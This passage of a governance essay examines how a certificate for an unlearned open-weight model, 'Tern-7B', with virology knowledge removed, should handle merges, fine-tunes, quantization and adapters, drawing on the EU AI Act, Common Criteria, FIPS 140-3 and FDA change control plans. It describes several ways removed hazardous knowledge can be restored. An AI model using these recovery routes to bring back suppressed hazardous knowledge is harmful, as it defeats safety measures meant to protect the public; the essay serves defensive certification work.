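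These merges were designed to preserve the forgetting, whereas a stranger merging Tern-7B may not know about it. An examiner could run the missing experiment with little effort by averaging the certified model with its original at several values of $\lambda$ and testing each merged model on the virology questions.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI count whatever the original provider does to a model after the start of its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Tern-7B would therefore be the same model before and after unlearning. That makes sense for continuing legal duties, but a certificate has to distinguish the two versions.

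According to the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*, an outsider who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In one of its examples, a company that modestly fine-tunes a model and puts it in a customer chatbot is responsible for the chatbot as an AI system but takes on no duties as a model provider.

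Recital 109 of the Act suggests that a modifier who does become a provider has duties only for the modification. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties are to document the changes and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier must meet all the systemic-risk duties and notify the Commission, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains.

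Averaging two models of Tern-7B's size takes about 21 billion arithmetic operations and no training, so a merge can't reach the Commission's one-third compute criterion. It's less clear whether restoring hazardous knowledge could still count as a significant change in capabilities. The Commission's FAQ presents meeting the compute criterion as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, treats compute as only one possible trigger and notes that the guidelines don't specify whether a modifier's successive changes are counted together.

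Article 53 of the Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026, exempts providers of open-weight models from preparing technical documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a provider must license the model so that people can use, modify and distribute it, and must make the weights, architecture and usage information public. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. According to the Commission's FAQ, the provider also must not charge for the model, and it still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

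If a certifier told Tern-7B's owner to forbid modifications, the owner could therefore lose the exemption. The certifier could more safely require a notice that the certificate doesn't cover altered versions.

For models without systemic risk, none of these duties requires a modifier to check whether removed knowledge has returned. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* warns more generally that the Act's treatment of open-source models and fine-tuning may create loopholes.

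Civil liability could reach further. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, argues that someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive and may be liable for defects. They propose judging whether a change is substantial by combining a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This combined test is not current law, but it would suit knowledge removal much better than a compute threshold alone.

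### What licences require

Under Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License*, anyone who uses a Llama model or its outputs to create or improve a model they then distribute must begin that model's name with "Llama". Distributed copies of Llama must also include a text file with an attribution notice. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* has the same two requirements. The naming rule covers outputs, so it applies to distilled models as well as merges.

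The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight developers use, has no such naming rule. It requires people who distribute modified files to mark them as changed and to keep existing notices, but not to explain what they changed or how. The MIT licence requires only that copies keep the copyright and permission notice.

An examiner couldn't tell from any of this whether a derived model came from a checkpoint before or after unlearning. If Meta released an unlearned Llama alongside the original, derivatives of both could have the same prefix and notice. A useful notice would give the hash of every parent and adapter, the merge weights, and a description of any further training.

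### Lineage records on public hubs

Hugging Face, the largest public hub, lets uploaders state a model's parent, its licence and the method that produced it, but they often don't. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models there and found that more than half of the licence and method fields were empty.

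They then trained classifiers to fill the gaps using each model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. The number of chains in which every step had a known method rose from 31,795 to 131,788, so about three-quarters of the chains now traceable had not been before. Many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to belong to longer sequences. These results depend on the classifiers' predictions, which can be wrong. The method would also help little with Tern-7B, because unlearning doesn't change the architecture, so the configuration files before and after would probably be identical.

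*Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) used a simple program to extract every model name from the descriptions of derived models, and found the correct parent among them in 54.3% of 2,055 test cases. A method that used only the network of links between models ranked the correct parent first in 44.2%. The benchmark had removed the structured part of each description, which may contain a field for the base model, so the full descriptions may identify the parent more often. *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community* (2026) combined several kinds of metadata to reconstruct family trees because any single field could be incomplete.

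These records are good enough for research on the ecosystem as a whole, but they can't support a certificate, which would need a model's exact parent checkpoint. Merges make the problem worse because every parent has its own history, and one undocumented parent is enough to bring back the removed knowledge.

The weights themselves can provide some of the missing evidence. If the owner gives the examiner the original Tern-7B, the examiner can estimate how much of the unlearning update a derived model still contains:

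$$c = \frac{(\theta_{\text{derived}} - \theta_{\text{original}})\cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

The result is 1 for the certified model, 0 for the original and $1-\lambda$ for a merge of the two. It's also roughly $1-\lambda$ for a merge with a sibling whose own changes are unrelated to the unlearning. A low value would expose a false claim of descent from the certified checkpoint. But a high value wouldn't show that the knowledge is still gone, because a short fine-tune might restore it while leaving most of the update in place.

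### Four rules for responsibility

The certifier has to decide whether a derived model may use the certificate, and who is responsible if that model reveals virology knowledge. The candidate rules differ on both questions.

**The original developer answers for foreseeable reversal.** The developer chose the unlearning method and published the weights, and only the developer could have filtered the training data instead. Published experiments have made reversal by fine-tuning easy to foresee. But the developer can't control strangers, and anyone with enough virology papers can teach the subject to a model that never knew it. The rule could also discourage unlearning, since a developer who made no promise about virology would have nothing to answer for. Hacker and Holweg would generally protect the developer from liability for risks that arise only from someone else's use, except where, for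 example, the developer failed to warn about known limitations. Under that approach, Tern-7B's owner would have to disclose how much fine-tuning the removal had withstood.

**The modifier answers for the modification.** The modifier chooses the data, the adapters and the other models in a merge. EU law already tends to assign responsibility this way. But many modifiers are hobbyists who may not know that a parent model was unlearned, and they can't easily test for virology knowledge if the examiner keeps the questions secret. Small changes by different people can also add up to a violation. If five successive fine-tunes each raise Tern-7B's score by one point, the score goes from 26% to 31% and exceeds the limit, although no single change is larger than chance variation in the test.

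**The host answers for what it serves.** There are far fewer hosting companies than modifiers, and a host knows which weights and adapters it has loaded. It can test a model before offering it and withdraw it later. This works for a company that runs a few dozen models but not for a hub that stores files, such as Hugging Face, which has over two million models. At half an hour each, recovery tests would take one machine about 114 years. Models that people run on their own computers have no host to hold responsible.

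**The certificate never extends to derivatives.** This rule limits the certificate to the model the examiner tested, and it doesn't depend on lineage records. An exact copy under a new name doesn't count as a derivative, because its hash still matches. The US cryptographic standard FIPS 140 has a procedure for such rebranding. The rule's drawback is that careful modifiers get no credit for starting from a certified model. It also doesn't settle who is responsible for harm.

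The last rule is the best default for the certificate, because the others assign blame without providing evidence about the new weights. A modifier who supplies the parents' hashes and the training records could still apply for a separate certificate, which would require a new recovery test. Anyone who advertises an untested derivative as certified, whether modifier or host, should answer for that claim.

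The original developer should remain responsible for the original certificate, and derivatives can provide evidence against that certificate. Suppose someone else fine-tunes Tern-7B on harmless medical conversations and its virology score rises to 58%. A comparison model that never had the knowledge scores 29% after the same training, so Tern-7B's weights probably still contained the virology. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping the base model so that investigators can trace a fault to the developer or the modifier. Here the fault would lie with the removal, and the examiner should suspend Tern-7B's own certificate even though its owner has changed nothing.

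## How Common Criteria and FIPS 140 treat changed products

Security certifiers have long had to decide whether a changed product keeps its certificate, and two schemes, Common Criteria and FIPS 140, have detailed rules for this. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating IT products such as smart cards and firewalls, and participating governments recognise each other's certificates. FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys. The US standards institute NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run its validation programme.

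A vendor can lose its US government customers if an update causes its module to lose FIPS 140 validation. Under NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025), data encrypted by a module without validation counts as unprotected plaintext.

### The effect on the evidence

A Common Criteria certificate applies to one version of a product or of a defined part of it. The developer states in a "security target" what the product does and how thoroughly evaluators should examine it. A laboratory then evaluates the product, and a national authority issues the certificate. *Assurance Continuity* (2021), from the Common Criteria Development Board (CCDB), describes what happens when the developer later changes the product.

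The developer has to write an impact analysis report, which takes five steps:

1. Identify the certified version and the evidence behind its certificate.
2. Describe every change to the product and to the way the developer makes it.
3. Go through the evidence item by item, including the design documents, user guidance, tests and vulnerability analysis, and ask whether the change affects it.
4. Update the affected evidence and repeat tests where necessary.
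5. Conclude whether the overall effect on assurance is minor or major, and explain why.

The authority reviews the report and makes the final decision. A minor change leads to *maintenance*, in which the authority adds the new version to the existing certificate's listing and publishes a report on what changed, usually without new laboratory tests of the product. A major change leads to *re-evaluation*. The laboratory examines the changed product, reusing earlier results for the unchanged parts, and the authority issues a new certificate. The re-evaluated version becomes the baseline for later changes.

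CCDB's examples of minor and major changes are general. For a bank card, they would work out roughly like this:

| Change | Likely decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The card gets a new product name | Minor | Only the identifier changes |
| The issuer adds a loyalty app outside the certified part | Minor | The certified part and its interface stay the same |
| The developer switches to another version-control tool | Minor | The other evidence still holds, if the developer can show this |
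| The card gains a fingerprint check as a claimed security function | Major | The claims about the product change |
| The factory weakens the protection of its chip designs | Major | The change may expose secrets that the card's security depends on |
| A programmer fixes a bug in the encryption code | Either | The effect of a bug fix isn't predictable |

Smart cards also have their own guidance. JIL's *Assurance Continuity Practical Cases for Smart Cards and similar devices* covers only vulnerability assessment, in which evaluators look for ways to attack the card. Vulnerability assessment is the closest equivalent to Tern-7B's recovery test.

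CCDB distinguishes between a change's effect on the product and its effect on assurance. A tiny change may destroy assurance, even if a change to many parts of the product may leave it intact. For example, if changing one line of a smart card's encryption code makes its running time depend on the secret key, an attacker who can time the card may be able to work out the key. This principle suits knowledge removal much better than the European Commission's compute threshold.

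The principle also has a weakness, because the less the original evaluation examined, the more changes count as minor. At EAL1, the lowest assurance level, a change to the source code counts as minor because the evidence doesn't cover source code. If Tern-7B's certificate were based only on the 1,000 virology questions, the owner could call any fine-tune minor as long as the score stayed the same. Because the certificate is also based on a recovery test, the owner would have to show that the fine-tune hadn't affected that result either, and the only reliable way to do that is to repeat the test.

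### Minor changes can add up

CCDB requires re-evaluation when several minor changes together have a major effect on security. The current rules, version 3.1 of February 2024, are more explicit. According to their Japanese translation, CCDB's *保証継続* (2024), a series of changes that each went through maintenance can count as one major change because their effects on security combine.

*JISEC-Assurance Continuity*, from IPA, the agency that runs Japan's scheme, asks developers who use maintenance repeatedly to check for this by comparing each new version with both the originally certified product and the previous version.

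A certifier of knowledge removal should likewise compare each new version of Tern-7B with the certified checkpoint, which would expose a series of rises in the virology score that are each too small to notice. The examiner should compare recovery-test results in the same way, because relearning can become easier while the ordinary score stays at 26%.

The 2021 rules generally allowed maintenance for up to two years after certification, though each national scheme could lengthen or shorten that period. Since version 3.0 of the rules, developers can use maintenance until the original certificate expires, normally after five years. The two-year limit still applies as a transition rule to products evaluated under an older edition of the criteria, which is also numbered 3.1 on Common Criteria's *Publications* page.

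Five years would be too long for a served language model. Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 changes a year across commercial endpoints. At that rate, a model would change about four times in five years. Researchers would probably also have found better ways to recover the removed knowledge by then.

### Losing a certificate without changing the product

Maintenance checks only whether a change weakened the original evidence. It gives no assurance against attacks discovered after certification, which can make even an unchanged product easy to break.

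Common Criteria certificates once remained valid unless an authority withdrew them. CCDB's *Certificate validity* (2021) describes a decision, effective from June 2019, to limit their validity. It explains that the five-year default is administrative and that a certificate is technically valid only at the time of issue, because nobody can predict how attacks will develop.

To extend the certificate of an unchanged product, its owner can ask for a *re-assessment*. The laboratory updates its list of possible weaknesses, adds newly published attacks and repeats penetration tests where necessary. It then checks whether the product still withstands attackers at the level stated in its security target. The consequences depend on the result and on whether the owner publishes the report:

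| Result | Report published | Report kept private |
|---|---|---|
| The product still reaches its certified level | The certificate's validity is extended | No change |
| The product falls short | The certificate stays valid, but the level now reached must be public | The certificate is no longer valid and moves to the archive |

IPA makes the owner choose before the re-assessment whether the report will be private or public, and doesn't allow a switch from private to public after the owner applies. An owner who chose privacy therefore can't keep the certificate by publishing the report after a bad result.

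Unlearning research shows why re-assessment is needed. A model certified before Zhang and colleagues published their 4-bit rounding results in 2024 could have passed every standard test and still failed the rounding test, with its weights unchanged since certification.

Re-assessment under Common Criteria is voluntary, and an owner who suspects that a new attack works has a reason not to ask for one. A knowledge-removal certifier should therefore be able to order a re-assessment when a credible new recovery method appears, and suspend the certificate if the owner refuses.

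Second, a failed product can keep its certificate if the owner publishes the result. This makes some sense for a smart card, which may still stop amateurs after it no longer stops experts. A buyer can read the new level and decide whether it is enough. But Tern-7B's certificate has a single limit of 30% on the virology score. If a new attack raises the score to 55%, the certificate's claim fails, and publishing the result doesn't restore it. The certificate should then end, though the examiner could issue a weaker one that states which attacks the removal still withstands.

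### Twelve routes in FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 lists the kinds of change in advance and specifies what the laboratory must do for each one. Version 2.4 of NIST's manual, which NIST has since archived, has twelve routes:

| Route | What changes | Code changes allowed | Standard regression tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor update | Contact details or wording | None | None |
| Vendor-affirmed environment | The list of platforms the vendor vouches for | None | None |
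| Non-security-relevant | Parts that affect no security requirement | Limited | None, but the laboratory tests anything affected |
| Algorithm update | An existing algorithm passes newly available tests | None | None, apart from the algorithm tests |
| Operational environment update | The tested platforms | Only what the platform needs | Full set |
| Rebrand | The name and vendor | Only what the new name needs | None |
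| Sub-chip port | The same cryptographic circuit moves to another chip | Only what the chip needs | Full set |
| Update | Some security features | Less than 30% in each category | Full set |
| Vulnerability fix | Code behind a publicly known flaw | Only the fix and its direct consequences | Selected tests |
| Algorithm transition | Use of an algorithm that NIST is phasing out | Only what the transition needs | Selected tests |
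| Physical enclosure | The casing | None | Physical security tests |
| Full submission | A new module, or changes too large for the other routes | Any | Full testing |

For a **non-security-relevant change**, the laboratory checks the module rather than accepting the vendor's word that nothing important has changed. It reviews all the requirements that apply to the module, identifies those the change affects and any previously untested ones it has made relevant, and runs the corresponding tests.

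Moving a module to a new **operational environment**, such as a different operating system, requires the full set of regression tests even though the module stays the same. The vendor may adjust the code only where necessary to make it run, for example by changing compiler settings, and may not include unrelated bug fixes.

In a **rebrand**, another company sells the same module under its own name. The laboratory confirms that the two modules are identical. The original maker must give written permission that states who controls the code and who is responsible for later updates.

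An **update** may change security features if it changes less than 30% of each of five categories: algorithms, keys and other sensitive parameters, security services, self-tests, and the module's security states. For example, changing two of ten services counts as 20% of that category. An update could therefore change nearly 30% of every category. NIST can overrule the vendor's calculation and require a full submission.

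An update also has to meet all current guidance, whereas a non-security-relevant change generally has to meet only the guidance that applied at the original validation. This can matter because the guidance keeps changing. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* page lists new guidance on random-number generators and environmental testing from 20 November 2026. For knowledge removal, the equivalent rule would require any new weight file to pass the current recovery tests, which may be harder than those the certified checkpoint passed.

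A vulnerability fix has a faster route to validation. The laboratory tests the requirements that the fix affects and runs selected regression tests. The vendor doesn't have to meet most guidance published since the original submission. The old version normally loses its validation because its flaw is now public, but NIST may make an exception if the vendor shows that instructions in the module's published security policy are enough to prevent the attack.

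NIST also requires the laboratory to determine, before approving a vulnerability fix, that the vendor made no other modifications. If a different laboratory did the original tests, the vendor must give the new laboratory the source code of both versions. The new laboratory must then rule out all other modifications, "including unintentional" ones.

### Versions, platforms and status

A certificate can list several versions of a module and several platforms. After a non-security-relevant change, any version, configuration or platform that the laboratory didn't retest must be removed from the certificate, unless the laboratory explains why it needed no test. One test can cover several products if they run identical compiled code. If the same source code compiles to different binary files, the laboratory must test each one.

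FIPS 140 validations can be active, historical or revoked. An active validation usually lasts five years. It becomes historical when it expires or when NIST phases out an algorithm that the module depends on. Federal agencies shouldn't buy historical modules for new systems, but after weighing the risk they may keep using the ones they already have. A revoked validation no longer counts as evidence of compliance.

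A module's status can change even if its vendor does nothing. Lawlor (2025), in a talk for the test laboratory Lightship Security, said that all certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, would expire on 22 September 2026. Vendors could no longer submit revalidations under that standard.

Vendors and users can also run a validated module on an untested platform and affirm that it still works, but NIST extends its own assurance to a new platform only after retesting. A removal certificate could make the same distinction for inference software and chips by listing the configurations the examiner tested separately from those that only the host vouches for. The host would have to display that difference to users, because most of them would never look up the certificate.

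### The wait for a decision

Slow decisions limit the usefulness of even well-designed rules. NIST (2026) acknowledges that it has struggled to keep up with the number of modules to review and the pace of software releases, and is exploring automation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel module shows that the module was in the process for at least 341 days, including 250 days waiting for the review to start.

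Lawlor counted 236 modules in process in late September 2025 and seven validations issued in August and September. At that pace, validating them all would take more than five years, though two months may not be typical. NIST had introduced interim validations, which last two years and rely more on the laboratory's own work, but Lawlor reported that they had not significantly shortened the wait.

If a served model changed every fourteen months and each change took 341 days to approve, its certificate would be valid only about a fifth of the time. A knowledge-removal certifier could probably work faster, since a short recovery run can take as little as half an hour and most of the delay would come from people reviewing the results. The certifier could let an accredited laboratory lift a suspension as soon as the model passes, and check a sample of those decisions later.

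### Security-relevant parts and neural networks

FIPS 140-3 separates security-relevant parts from the rest. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Resources* page has tables of hardware differences and the tests each requires. A module with different fans needs only a list of parts, with no testing. If the power supply is different, the laboratory checks that the module starts and completes its self-test. A USB drive built around a different processor core needs complete regression testing because the core affects the cryptographic calculations.

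These judgements are possible because engineers designed the module in separate parts and know which parts handle keys. Nobody can sort Tern-7B's weights this way, because training spreads knowledge across them. Some methods estimate how much each weight matters to the removed material, but none is reliable enough to establish which weights are safe to change.

Even in cryptographic hardware, changes that might affect randomness are hard to sort this way. Secure keys need unpredictable numbers, which a module may get from small physical variations, such as the timing of its disk drive. NIST's tables mark a disk's capacity as irrelevant to security, but NIST warns in a note that such equivalences don't hold for the source of randomness. The number of platters in a disk or the gas inside it can affect the air turbulence that some drives use as a source. The vendor and laboratory therefore have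 to analyse randomness across all the differences between devices.

Knowledge in a neural network is more like this randomness than like a self-contained encryption routine, so the examiner can't use the location or intended function of part of the network as grounds for exempting it from testing.

The 30% rule fails for the same reason. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes almost every weight a little, so it would exceed a limit based on the number of changed weights. An adapter can restore the removed knowledge, but it would count as no change because it leaves the original weight file untouched. Measuring the size of the changes wouldn't solve the problem, since a small change in the right direction can be enough to restore the knowledge.

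The written impact analysis is also less useful for model weights than for program code. A laboratory can read the differences between two versions of a program and see what the vendor did, but two versions of Tern-7B differ by billions of small numerical changes that no one can interpret this way. The owner's training log would record the data and settings used, but not what the model learned. An impact analysis can still identify which tests to repeat, but it can't replace those tests when the weights are new.

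NIST validates an encryption algorithm by comparing its output with known correct answers. A removal test, by contrast, has to show that knowledge is absent, and it can sample only some of the questions and recovery methods someone might try. Passing a selected set of regression tests is therefore weaker evidence for a language model than for an encryption module.

These differences rule out a "minor change" category for edits to the weights that relies on the owner's reasoning alone. The security schemes can still guide the treatment of changes that produce a fixed and repeatable result, which are easier to handle. If the owner says that a new file is only a 4-bit version of the certified checkpoint, the laboratory can repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the hashes. If they match, nothing else changed. The file is still a new binary and needs its own test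 unless it was already on the certificate.

The served system around the model is also more modular than the weights, so a certifier can list its components and decide in advance what a change to each requires. A new colour scheme for the chat page, like a new fan, needs no test, but a new search tool does because it can supply the removed knowledge. Components can still interact, as Lin, Xu and colleagues found when they combined memory with search, so the certifier also has to test them together.

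The rule for vulnerability fixes can apply to knowledge-removal certificates with one change. Suppose someone discovers a short fine-tune that restores Tern-7B's virology knowledge, and the owner responds by unlearning the model again. The old checkpoint should lose its certificate at once. The replacement needs the full virology exam and all the current recovery tests rather than the shortened set, because nobody can confirm that the new training changed only what was intended.

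NIST's exception for flaws that instructions can mitigate would help only a hosted service. If the newly discovered attack used a prompt instead of fine-tuning, a tested filter might justify keeping the system claim in force while the owner prepared new weights, but it would not support the weights claim.

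## Changes approved in advance: the FDA's control plans

Under Common Criteria and FIPS 140, a vendor usually changes its product before finding out how the change affects its certificate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get future changes authorised in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with the device. The plan lists the changes, how they will be tested and their limits. If the FDA authorises both the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make those changes without asking again.

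Without a plan, a manufacturer needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is a serious obstacle for AI devices, because retraining on new data is the normal way to improve a model. The consultancy Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 295 AI devices that the FDA cleared in 2025, after an average of 150 days. At that pace, a manufacturer that retrained its model twice a year would have a submission under review for about 300 days of the year.

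Congress gave control plans a legal basis in December 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) became final in December 2024, and a new version followed in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version, which has the same three-part plan and six example devices. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer has to follow its plan once FDA has authorised it.

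### The three parts of a plan

The *description of modifications* lists the intended changes. The FDA recommends listing a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also state how often updates will happen, whether software or people will install them, and whether every device gets the same update or each hospital gets its own.

The *modification protocol* explains how the manufacturer will make and check each change. It covers four subjects:

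- **Data management.** The manufacturer describes how it will collect new data and decide the correct answer for each case, which FDA calls the reference standard. Developers must have no access to the test data while they work on the model.
- **Retraining.** The protocol names the parts of the model that may change and the event that starts retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
- **Performance evaluation.** The manufacturer sets its measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest version, and checks that properties it didn't mean to change have stayed the same.
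- **Update procedures.** These cover installation, notices to users, monitoring after release and, where applicable, criteria for returning to an earlier version.

The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of each change. It must also consider how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why this matters, because each change had looked beneficial to OpenAI on its own.

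### A patient monitor

One of FDA's hypothetical examples is software for intensive care that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Its sensitivity, the share of real emergencies it detects, may fall only within a set margin below the original device's. FDA leaves the numbers open, but the usual test for such a margin $m$ is

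$$(\hat s_{\text{new}} - \hat s_{\text{original}}) - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -m$$

where $\hat s$ is the measured sensitivity and SE is the standard error of the difference. Suppose the original detects 92% of emergencies, the retrained version detects 91.5%, the standard error is 0.6 points and the margin is 2 points. The left side is about −1.7, so the new version passes. If it also has significantly fewer false alarms, the manufacturer can release it, update the labelling and record the change in its own files.

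In the FDA's second scenario, the retrained model is just as sensitive and can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer wants to advertise this ability but needs a new submission to do so, even though nothing got worse, because the plan included neither the claim nor a way to test it.

### Changes outside the plan

The FDA considers three kinds of change suitable for a plan: higher measured performance, compatibility with new equipment or inputs, and better performance for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. In another of the FDA's examples, software that helps doctors assess skin lesions may move to new smartphones that meet the camera specifications in the plan, but a version for patients needs a new submission. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that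 a plan isn't blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model.

A change that isn't in the plan falls under FDA's ordinary rules, which may require a submission. If the change is in the plan but the manufacturer departs from the agreed method, a new submission is likely to be required. Releasing the changed device without one would generally make it "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself also generally requires authorisation.

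If a new version misses its pass mark, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release that version. The one exception is that the manufacturer may test again if it finds that the cause of the failure was unrelated to the plan. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) identifies this exception as a clarification in the final text.

Manufacturers should explain in the labelling that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan, so an update may change its performance, inputs or use. FDA recommends that after an update they describe what changed, the data behind it and the device's current performance. They should leave out changes that the user's version doesn't have yet, since including them would be misleading.

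### Few manufacturers use plans

Only 30 of the 295 devices that Innolitics counted for 2025 had an authorised plan. Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) found references to plans in 12 of 86 authorisations, or 14%. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes a research letter in which Patryk Dabek and colleagues examined plans from 2023 to 2025. They found that most makers of AI devices don't use plans and called this a "missed opportunity".

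The effort involved may be one reason. The law firm Ropes & Gray says that getting a plan authorised takes substantial work up front, and that it is not yet clear whether changes will reach users sooner. Manufacturers also still send the FDA separate submissions for changes to their own devices. In the second quarter of 2026, Innolitics counted 12 submissions of a shorter type meant for such changes, which included new model outputs and new patient groups.

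Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under a control plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the updated version had to meet the same targets for overall sensitivity and specificity as the original, and do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients. No patient could appear in both the training and test data.

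### The EU's rule on planned changes

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems. Before selling these systems, providers must put them through a conformity assessment, which checks them against the Act's requirements. Under Article 43(4), a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

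Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This exemption is fairly close to the FDA's approach. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) suggests that the Act may contradict control plans, but it reads Article 43 as exempting continued learning in general, which is broader than the actual exemption.

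The FDA reviews the plan, whereas under the Act the providers of many high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment alone. The Act also has much less detail on how to test a planned change. The provider must still comply with the Act's requirements after making the change, but no new assessment checks this. For a knowledge-removal certificate, foreseeing a change can't be enough to excuse it from testing, because an owner can easily foresee a fine-tune that will restore the removed virology knowledge.

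None of these duties apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review. Tern-7B is a model rather than a high-risk system, so these articles would apply to it only if someone built it into one.

### A draft plan for Tern-7B

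Tern-7B's owner expects to make two kinds of change often: short fine-tunes on clinic conversations and edits to the chat service's system prompt. A plan for both might look like this:

| | Clinic fine-tune | System-prompt edit |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Up to 100 training steps per update, and 500 in total since the certified checkpoint | New wording about tone, language or layout |
| Not allowed | Synthetic text from any model except the certified checkpoint; a higher learning rate than in the recovery test | Biology facts, new tools or documents, looser filters |
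| Virology exam, 4,000 secret questions | Below 28% at 16, 8 and 4 bits | Below 28% through the chat service |
| Recovery test, 500 steps on virology texts | Highest score during the run below 30% | Not needed, because the weights stay the same |
| Ordinary medical questions | At most 3 points below the certified checkpoint | At most 3 points below the current service |
| Claim that continues after a pass | Weights claim, and system claim if the service also passes the exam | System claim |

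These limits are illustrative, since there is no agreed standard. The two virology limits are 2 points above the certified checkpoint's scores of 26% and 28%, assuming it scores the same on the larger exam. The ordinary medical questions are included to catch a damaged model, which could also score low on virology. The owner could support the step limits with records of how earlier updates within the same bounds affected the model.

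The exam has four times as many questions as the original one because the limits are narrow. The standard error of a score $p$ on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

or 1.4 points for a score of 28% on 1,000 questions. If Tern-7B's true recovery score were still 28%, it would reach the 30% limit by chance in about one test in twelve. If its true score had risen to 32%, it would pass about equally often. With 4,000 questions the standard error is 0.7 points, and each error happens in only about 0.3% of tests. The drawback is the cost of having experts write so many questions.

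If any score misses its limit, the owner can't release the update, and the plan automatically closes for that kind of change until the examiner has found the cause. The plan also closes for fine-tunes once the owner has used all 500 steps. It closes for all changes after twelve months or when the examiner confirms that a new recovery method works. If a version already in use fails a later test, the examiner suspends the affected claim and the service returns to the last version that still passes.

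The virology limits are set from the certified checkpoint's scores and don't move with each update, so small rises can't add up unnoticed.

### Testing for absence

Much of the FDA's framework would work for Tern-7B with little change. The examiner can approve a short list of changes, fix the limits before seeing any results, and keep the questions secret. Comparing each version with both the original and its predecessor is just as useful here, and so is assessing the changes together. The equivalent of the labelling rules would be a public version history with the hash of every approved file.

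The testing is harder to transfer. A patient monitor has a defined task, and the manufacturer can estimate its performance from a representative sample of patients. Tern-7B's certificate states that certain knowledge is absent, and the people who matter most are trying to find it. A representative sample of questions wouldn't predict their success, because they will look for the one prompt or fine-tune that works and share it with others. The plan's tests should therefore include the strongest known recovery methods, even if ordinary users would never try them.

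Removal also has no agreed reference test. In the FDA's example of software that recommends ventilator settings, the manufacturer retrains the model as planned but has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol, and that alone takes the change outside the plan. Applied strictly to Tern-7B, the same rule would penalise an examiner for adopting a better recovery test. The plan should instead let the examiner add tests or make them harder at any time, but any weakening of the tests would need a new plan. The examiner should also run any added test on the certified checkpoint, because a failure there would mean that the original removal was inadequate.

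Marking written answers adds another problem if the examiner uses a language model as the judge. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance asks for justified reference standards but sets no validation thresholds for such judges. If the judge changed between two tests, Tern-7B's score could fall even though the model had not changed. The plan would have to name the judge's exact version, and if the examiner replaced the judge, they would need to re-mark the certified checkpoint's answers.

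The FDA's exception for repeated tests needs a tighter limit. A second test is reasonable if the marking software misread the answers. But an owner could also blame a real failure on bad luck, which leaves no fault to find. On the 1,000-question exam, a model whose true recovery score was 32% would have about a 58% chance of passing at least once in ten independent tries. The plan should allow only one repeat, and only after the examiner has documented a fault in the test.

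The FDA can weigh a small loss in one measure against a gain in another, as with the patient monitor's sensitivity and false alarms. But improving Tern-7B as a clinic assistant doesn't make its virology removal any more complete, so that improvement doesn't justify raising the plan's 30% limit.

Monitoring after release works much less well for knowledge removal than for medical devices. Hospitals can notice and report when a device misses an emergency, but someone who gets a dangerous laboratory method from Tern-7B is unlikely to report it. The absence of reports is almost no evidence that the removal still holds, so the examiner would have to keep testing the model.

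The owner can return the chat service to an earlier version but can't recall published weights that people have already downloaded. The examiner should therefore run the tests on each fine-tuned file before the owner publishes it. This gives the owner less independence than a device manufacturer gets from a plan, but the owner still knows the tests and the required results in advance.

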